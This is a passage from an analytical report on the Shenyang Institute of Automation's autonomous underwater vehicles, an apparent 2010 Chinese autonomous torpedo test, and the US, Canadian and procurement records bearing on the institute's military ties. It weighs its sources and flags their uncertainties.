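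The newspaper story's strongest evidence of military intent is its direct quotations. Xu's team reportedly wrote that pre-positioned underwater weapons will "play a critical role" in future naval combat, and that AUVs, missiles and torpedoes could lie on the seabed for a long time. Small systems would act as base stations for reconnaissance. Large ones would connect many seabed bases, uncrewed submersibles and observation networks, with functions that include "centralised attack". These passages would fit the review's survey of applications. They concern a whole class of systems, and engineers can forecast such weapons without building one. The translation also has at least one careless error, expanding AUV as "unmanned aerial vehicles".

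Chen paraphrases the scientists when giving the more alarming details of Abyss itself, including target identification and weapons delivery. The newspaper appears to have added the strategic context. It mentions Taiwan, the South China Sea and the USS Connecticut, an American submarine that hit an underwater mountain in 2021, but attributes none of this to Xu's team.

Xu's group also proposed similar stations for civilian use in the Indian Ocean and the Arctic, to monitor mining, volcanic eruptions and the effects of climate change. It acknowledged that pressure and corrosion wear out components, as the loss of the American research vehicle Nereus at 9,900 metres in 2014 had shown. It also said that the stations could store only so much energy, that the software's decision-making was still a challenge, and that communication links at great depth had to trade bandwidth against security.

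According to its scientists, SIA had built and tested a seabed station with a resident AUV, but the armed version was still a plan. Abyss may also explain the "underwater pre-deployed systems" that SIA's marine technology centre lists on its website. That term is close to the paper's "pre-positioned weapons", but it could also cover sensors.

SIA's later paper *Research on Autonomous Bottom-Landing Technology of Deep-Sea AUVs* (2025) describes a cheaper way to stay on the seabed, using an AUV that lands without a docking station. The vehicle changes its buoyancy to sink, extends two legs to keep its instruments out of the mud, and changes its buoyancy again to leave. It can land at several sites in one dive, whereas most earlier designs dropped a weight to rise and so could land only once. The engineers tested it in a pool, a lake and the sea, and collected data from 56 dives to within a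 metre of the bottom.

The engineers present the vehicle as a tool for surveys and environmental monitoring, but they also claim "multi-site covert residency" and fault earlier designs for being unable to carry out covert missions. Since geologists have little need for concealment, the wording suggests that the team had naval users in mind, although they name none and describe no weapon.

### What SIA's vehicles decide for themselves

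In these accounts, "autonomous" covers at least three abilities. The first is navigation, in which a vehicle finds its way, avoids obstacles and manages its power. The second is target recognition, in which its software classifies what its sensors pick up, for example as a warship or a trawler. The third is deciding to attack, which is the subject of much of the argument over autonomous weapons. A vehicle can be very good at navigation without having either of the other abilities.

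In *China advances unmanned underwater capabilities*, Wong describes Sea Whale 2000 as a torpedo-shaped AUV 3 metres long, with a displacement of 200 kilograms, a top speed of 2 knots and a maximum depth of 2,000 metres. In a South China Sea trial that CAS announced in November 2019, it covered about 1,086 nautical miles (2,011 kilometres) in 37 days, a Chinese record. Wong points out that this equals the distance of a round trip from the Yulin naval base on Hainan to the Spratly Islands, though CAS did not publish the route.

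The average speed is easy to work out:

1,086 nautical miles ÷ (37 × 24 hours) = 1,086 ÷ 888 ≈ 1.2 knots

That is about 2.3 kilometres an hour, or 54 kilometres a day. It is more than twice the speed of a Sea Wing glider, but far too slow to chase a ship.

SIA said that artificial intelligence extended the vehicle's endurance through smart navigation and power management. Some simple physics shows why speed matters so much here. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, *v*, while the computer and sensors draw a steady power, *P*, however fast the vehicle moves. The energy used per mile is therefore proportional to

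*P*/*v* + *kv*²

where *k* depends on the hull and the propeller. If the vehicle goes too slowly, the electronics drain the battery before it gets far. If it goes too fast, drag does. The energy per mile is lowest when propulsion takes half as much power as the electronics. At 1.2 knots, Sea Whale 2000 would need about 63 per cent less propulsion energy per mile than at its top speed. Software that picks the right speed, switches off idle sensors and makes use of currents can add days to a mission.

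None of this involves choosing a target. Wong lists sensors for currents, temperature, salinity and trace chemicals, which suit an environmental survey. Submarine crews could also use these readings, as they could the Sea Wing's. The bottom-landing AUV of 2025 has similar autonomy, with software that checks whether a patch of seabed is suitable and corrects the vehicle's tilt.

The accounts differ in how much they attribute to the machine, and in whether they connect it with SIA:

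| Vehicle | Navigation | Target recognition | Decision to attack | Link to SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Whale 2000 (Wong) | Yes, tested at sea | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Developer |
| Planned XLUUVs, 2018 (Chen, Asia Times) | Yes, planned | Civilian and military ships, planned | Commanders | Lin confirmed the programme |
| Abyss (South China Morning Post) | Yes, with docking | "Target identification" | Remote activation; later approval not mentioned | Developer |
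| HEU test vehicle, 2010 (South China Morning Post) | Yes, on a preset route | Yes, in a staged test | Software | None reported |

There is much less evidence about capabilities other than navigation. Asia Times quoted the 2018 researchers as saying the vehicles would distinguish civilian from military vessels, and Chen included target identification among the Abyss AUV's tasks. Neither gave test results, and Fedasiuk still doubted Chinese target recognition in 2021.

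Abyss is the closest thing to an autonomous weapon in any account of SIA's work. A remote signal would activate the vehicle, which would identify a target and deliver a weapon. If no human had to confirm the target after activation, the armed version would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But a commander might well keep a veto over the target, and Xu's team listed decision-making and long-range communication among the unsolved problems.

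### The test by Harbin Engineering University

The one reported Chinese test in which an underwater vehicle found and attacked a target without human help was the work of Harbin Engineering University (HEU), not the Shenyang institute. *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* (Chen, 2021) describes the project, which the military had funded and had just partly declassified. Liang Guolong and colleagues at HEU had published an account of it in the university's journal.

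The test took place in 2010, apparently off Fujian, in or near the Taiwan Strait. The South China Morning Post reported that the vehicle patrolled a preset route about 10 metres below the surface. The researchers had placed a decoy that imitated a submarine's noise. When its sonar picked up the sound, the vehicle switched to combat mode, tracked the decoy and hit it with an unarmed torpedo. Liang's team called this China's first attempt at such an attack "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

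Liang explained why the vehicle needed so much independence. On a crewed submarine, sonar operators adjust the equipment by hand and judge what they hear, and the captain makes the final decision. With nobody aboard, every subsystem must make its own decisions. The argument applies to any uncrewed submarine that works out of contact with its base, including the ones Lin described, and it suggests that the promise that commanders will decide will be harder to keep.

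Still, the 2010 test was much easier than combat. The researchers chose the decoy's noise, and the vehicle may not have had to distinguish it from merchant ships or friendly submarines. Liang wrote that later vehicles had better sonar and could attack one target from several directions, but gave no record of their use in battle.

The newspaper's account of the test does not mention SIA. A reader could easily link SIA to it, though, because Fedasiuk's article opens by calling the gliders that Indonesian fishermen caught part of a research programme "first declassified in 2021". The date suggests this refers to Liang's disclosure. If so, the article connects SIA's unarmed gliders with HEU's torpedo test. SIA and HEU later worked together on Haidou-1, but that does not mean SIA took part in an attack trial ten years earlier.

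### The large vehicles of 2025

China has since shown vehicles much like those in the 2018 interview. The first large UUV it publicly displayed, the HSU-001, appeared at a parade in October 2019. It is only about 5 metres long, and Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* calls it "toy-like" compared with its successors.

Two of those successors appeared in the parade of September 2025. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, describes the HSU-100 as about 15 metres long and 3 metres in diameter, with two masts and a sonar along its flanks, and regards it as a reconnaissance vehicle. The AJX-002 is longer, at 18 to 20 metres, but only about a metre wide. Its quiet pump-jet drive would suit covert work, and Chinese commentary describes it as a minelayer. From parade images, Sullivan counts at least three HSU-100s and five AJX-002s and calls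 all eight operational, although a parade shows only that the hulls exist.

The larger vehicles in trials off Hainan match the 2018 description even more closely. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the shipbuilding group CSSC displayed a model of an uncrewed diesel-electric submarine 38 to 43 metres long. According to The War Zone's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder* (2024), one version would carry 8 to 12 torpedoes or missiles, another mines or smaller UUVs, and a third divers. Human controllers could communicate with it by satellite or acoustic link, but its degree of autonomy was unclear. The War Zone also thought it strongly resembled an unexplained submarine, about 45 metres long, that a CSSC shipyard launched in 2018, the year of Lin's interview.

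None of these accounts attributes a large vehicle to SIA, and neither Horowitz nor Sullivan mentions the 912 Project when describing the vehicles. The only companies they name are CSSC and, for the smaller UUV-300, the arms exporter Poly Technologies.

The 912 Project may have failed, or it may have produced something that China has not shown. SIA could also have supplied the control system for a hull that a shipbuilder designed, much as its engineers worked on the controls of the HR-01. That would explain how Lin could speak for an XLUUV programme whose visible products all come from other organisations, but nobody has published evidence for it.

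## Export-control listings and military procurement records

The US government has accused SIA of acquiring American goods for military use. Chinese military procurement notices show that SIA won four AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Because both records concern transactions, they are more direct evidence of military business than a glider found in a fishing net or a newspaper interview. But the US notice does not identify the goods, and the analysts who counted the contracts did not describe SIA's work.

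### The Entity List decision

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports of US-origin items need a licence. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added SIA and 35 others through *Addition of Entities, Revision and Correction of Entries, and Removal of Entities* (2022), a rule that took effect on 28 June 2022. The agency accused SIA and seven others of "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items in support of military applications".

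Most of the eight organizations in the group do marine work. Besides SIA, they are two units of the shipbuilder CSSC, four Highlander companies, whose business includes marine navigation and ocean information, and Laurel Technologies. The grouping suggests that SIA's marine work, rather than its factory robots, led to the listing, although the agency does not say so.

The agency did not name an item, project or end user in the notice. The goods could have been acoustic sensors, navigation units or ordinary software. The agency gave more detail elsewhere in the same rule, where it accused Scott Technologies, a company in the United Arab Emirates, of re-exporting aircraft parts to Syria.

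To list a body, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. This standard is well short of proof in court. The agency alleged that SIA had already acted against those interests, which is more than the standard requires. Presumably it holds facts to support the allegation, but it has not published them, and the listing rule was exempt from the usual period for public comment.

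A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes these decisions. A majority can add an organization to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep SIA there indefinitely. But the same rule removed Nanchang O-Film Tech, a Chinese company listed two years earlier, after it applied for removal.

Exporters now need a licence to send SIA anything the Export Administration Regulations cover. The regulations apply to American goods, software and technology even when a foreign company resells them, so a European dealer would need a US licence to sell SIA an American sonar. The agency reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it expects to refuse but may approve. In the same rule, the agency set a stricter "policy of denial" for six bodies accused of supplying Russia's military,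 with an exception for some food and medicine.

An Entity List entry does not freeze assets or stop Americans from buying SIA's products. It does not forbid joint papers either, because the regulations do not cover published research. Some accounts overstate the listing's effect. George Mason University (2022) told its researchers that the listing "prohibits exports" and dated it to 30 June, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. OpenSanctions' *China Academy of Science-Shenyang Institute of Automation*, an entry in a database of restricted parties, labels SIA a "sanctioned entity".

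### The Pentagon's research list

A second US list deals with research partnerships. The Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) must publish it under a 2019 defence act. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names ten CAS affiliates, including SIA. The list now covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The department says it has confirmed that these institutions engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely, but gives no reasons for individual institutions.

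USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* dates its newest entries to 23 July 2026. SIA does not appear in UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list*, which covers the previous update, from June 2025. SIA must therefore have been added either before that update or in July 2026.

The consequences have become much more serious. Since the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the department may not fund fundamental research at a university if the work involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. The US Navy pays for a good deal of civilian oceanography, so the ban matters more in SIA's field than in many others. An American oceanographer with navy funding could not join a study like the 2018 glider experiment near the Xisha Islands that included SIA engineers. It is less clear whether that scientist could use a Sea Wing glider bought from Deepfar,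 the company that sells SIA's design.

The ban covers only the department's own money, but the department also warns researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "may negatively impact their eligibility for federal funding". The University of Illinois repeated the warning and urged staff who already had collaborations in China to contact its research security office before continuing. Some scientists will probably drop partnerships that the law still allows.

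The list also includes SIA's older partners HEU and, since July 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Being listed therefore does little to distinguish SIA from institutions with much closer or much looser military ties.

The department's other China list, which is easy to confuse with this one, covers companies. The Department of Defense published it in June 2026 as the *Notice of Chinese military companies operating in the United States*, under Section 1260H of a different defence act. Kharon, a sanctions and trade-risk research firm, quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, as calling both lists "name and shame" measures with narrower requirements than the Entity List.

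### Canada and other governments

Canada listed SIA in January 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists institutions that the government considers the highest risk to national security because of their direct or indirect links to military, defence or state security bodies. The list restricts grants only in combination with a list of sensitive technologies, which includes robotics and autonomous systems. Canada's three research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation will refuse a grant if the project would advance one of those technologies and any of its researchers is affiliated with SIA or receives funding or in-kind support from it.

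The policy allows some cooperation. It exempts research that only uses an existing technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne, Minister Holland and Minister LeBlanc on new measures* (2024). A Canadian biologist who used an ordinary AUV to count fish would probably be exempt, but an engineer improving the AUV's navigation would not. The list does not exclude organizations from anything outside the grant policy, according to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations*.

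Canada's decision to list SIA may not be fully independent of the American one. The Canadian entry reads "China Academy of Science – Shenyang Institute of Automation", and the American rule of 2022 contains the same unusual variant of "Chinese Academy of Sciences". Canadian officials probably took the name from the US list, though they may also have had evidence of their own. They did not copy every American decision. A Government of Canada (2024) briefing explains that the Wuhan Institute of Virology is absent from the Canadian list because the US action against it concerned a separate issue.

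OpenSanctions records only Canadian and US listings for SIA, with none from Japan, Taiwan, Britain, the European Union or Australia. The absence of a record is only weak evidence that those governments have not listed it, because the entry also omits the Section 1286 list.

European universities can also consult a directory of 50 CAS research units that RAND Europe, a research institute, launched in May 2026. It uses six indicators to assess each unit's possible contribution to Chinese military capabilities, according to the University of Marburg's *RAND Europe Launches Chinese Academy of Sciences Directory* (2026). RAND describes its SIA profile as covering the institute's "participation in and support of Chinese defence activities". It uses the same sentence for the Yunnan Observatories and the other units in the directory, so the description is not a verdict on SIA in particular.

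### Four contracts in the procurement notices

The best public evidence of SIA's military sales is in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, where Fedasiuk also worked when profiling SIA in 2021. The paper covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two.

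The analysts searched the notices for Chinese keywords, including the words for "robot", "unmanned" and "autonomous". They then sorted the results twice, once with a longer set of keywords and once with a language model, and a person settled any disagreement between the two. The "AI-related" category is broad and covers data processing, simulation and factory robotics as well as autonomous vehicles and target recognition.

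The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) won 92 contracts worth at least $19.8 million, more than any other research institution. The Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA) won four of them. McFaul and colleagues credit subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, so the overall ranking of suppliers counts SIA as part of CAS and doesn't list it separately.

| Winner | AI-related contracts, 2023–2024 | Example given by McFaul and colleagues |
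|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 33 | Human-machine decision control system |
| CSSC | At least 26 | None |
| HEU | 10 | Model for reassigning missions within a swarm of UUVs |
| CAS Institute of Automation, Beijing | 5 | Algorithms to distinguish magnetic anomaly signals |
| SIA | 4 | None |

Four contracts show that SIA sells to the defence sector and continued to do so after the US listing, but not that it sells weapons or even underwater vehicles. The study doesn't give the contracts' titles or values. The buyer is also slightly uncertain, since the PLA issued most of the tenders but state-owned defence companies issued some.

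SIA's four contracts were probably small. Research institutions in the study received an average of about $161,000 per contract with a published value. At that rate, the four would have brought in about $650,000 over two years, compared with the more than $100 million a year in new contracts SIA reported in 2016.

HEU's swarm contract is far more informative than anything public about SIA's contracts. It covers a model that reassigns tasks among UUVs while they keep formation, which is clearly relevant to autonomous naval operations, although the model need not involve choosing or attacking targets.

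There is also some risk of confusing the two CAS institutes. Several endnotes in the study attach SIA's Chinese name, with one wrong character, to web pages of the Institute of Automation in Beijing. The main text counts the two institutes' contracts separately, so the figure of four is probably right. But the patents the study mentions on drone clustering and air combat algorithms belong to the Beijing institute.

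An earlier CSET study, *How the Chinese Military is Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, used 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The newer collection is about eight times larger, but the difference is a poor measure of how fast Chinese military demand for AI grew, because the two studies cover periods of different lengths and gathered their data differently.

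### What public notices leave out

Neither study can establish how much military work SIA does. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified documents and say they almost certainly underestimate the PLA's purchases. They also lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. Their study excludes contracts with no AI component, such as those for a hull or a pressure-proof battery.

The omissions matter most for the projects that have attracted the most attention. The 912 Project, which one of SIA's directors discussed in 2018, was reportedly classified, and the PLA would be very unlikely to advertise publicly for an armed version of Abyss, the seabed system that SIA has tested. Even a complete absence of public contracts with SIA would therefore be weak evidence about either project.

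Small public contracts can also lead to secret ones. McFaul and colleagues explain that a supplier who completes a public contract may gain access to invitation-only or single-source work. SIA's four contracts could be the public part of a larger relationship or almost all of it.

### Whether to list a research institute

Supporters of listing argue that a civilian label is a poor guide to what an institute does. In *Eyes Wide Open*, Stoff and Tiffert support this argument with the example of the CAS institute in Beijing, which attracted prestigious foreign partners despite its key role in China's police and surveillance systems. They want partners to examine an institute's mission, publications, spin-offs and commercial ties before cooperating. Their evidence does not apply to SIA, but the same checks would turn up the national defence award that SIA's marine technology centre claims on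 its website.

Restricting only laboratories that China designates as defence laboratories would be simpler, but could easily leave out SIA, which is best known for a state key laboratory of robotics. It would cover HEU, which has a national defence laboratory for underwater vehicles. CRSI (2026) used this criterion to study American research ties, but conceded that the distinction may be "a semantic exercise", since many other laboratories do extensive defence research or run classified programmes.

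After the July 2026 update, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "generalizing the concept of national security," according to Kharon. The ministry has an obvious interest in making this accusation, but some American analysts share part of the concern. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could disrupt productive research and weaken American science.

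The potential loss from restrictions is larger with CAS than with most institutions. CSET's *Fueling China's Innovation* ranks the academy second in the world, after Harvard, by number of top-cited researchers in 2022, and names SIA among the academy's leading producers of AI research. Much of SIA's other work, such as industrial robots and seabed surveys, has ordinary civilian uses, but the Entity List and the Pentagon's list cover the whole institute. Canada's rule at least depends on the technology involved.

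The case for restricting SIA is stronger than for a university with no known defence work, because SIA has military contracts and a defence award. The case for treating all its departments alike is weaker. McFaul and colleagues recommend detailed risk assessments instead of blanket rules. For SIA, such an assessment could start with the titles and buyers of the four contracts, which would show whether the military was paying for underwater vehicles, factory robots or something else.
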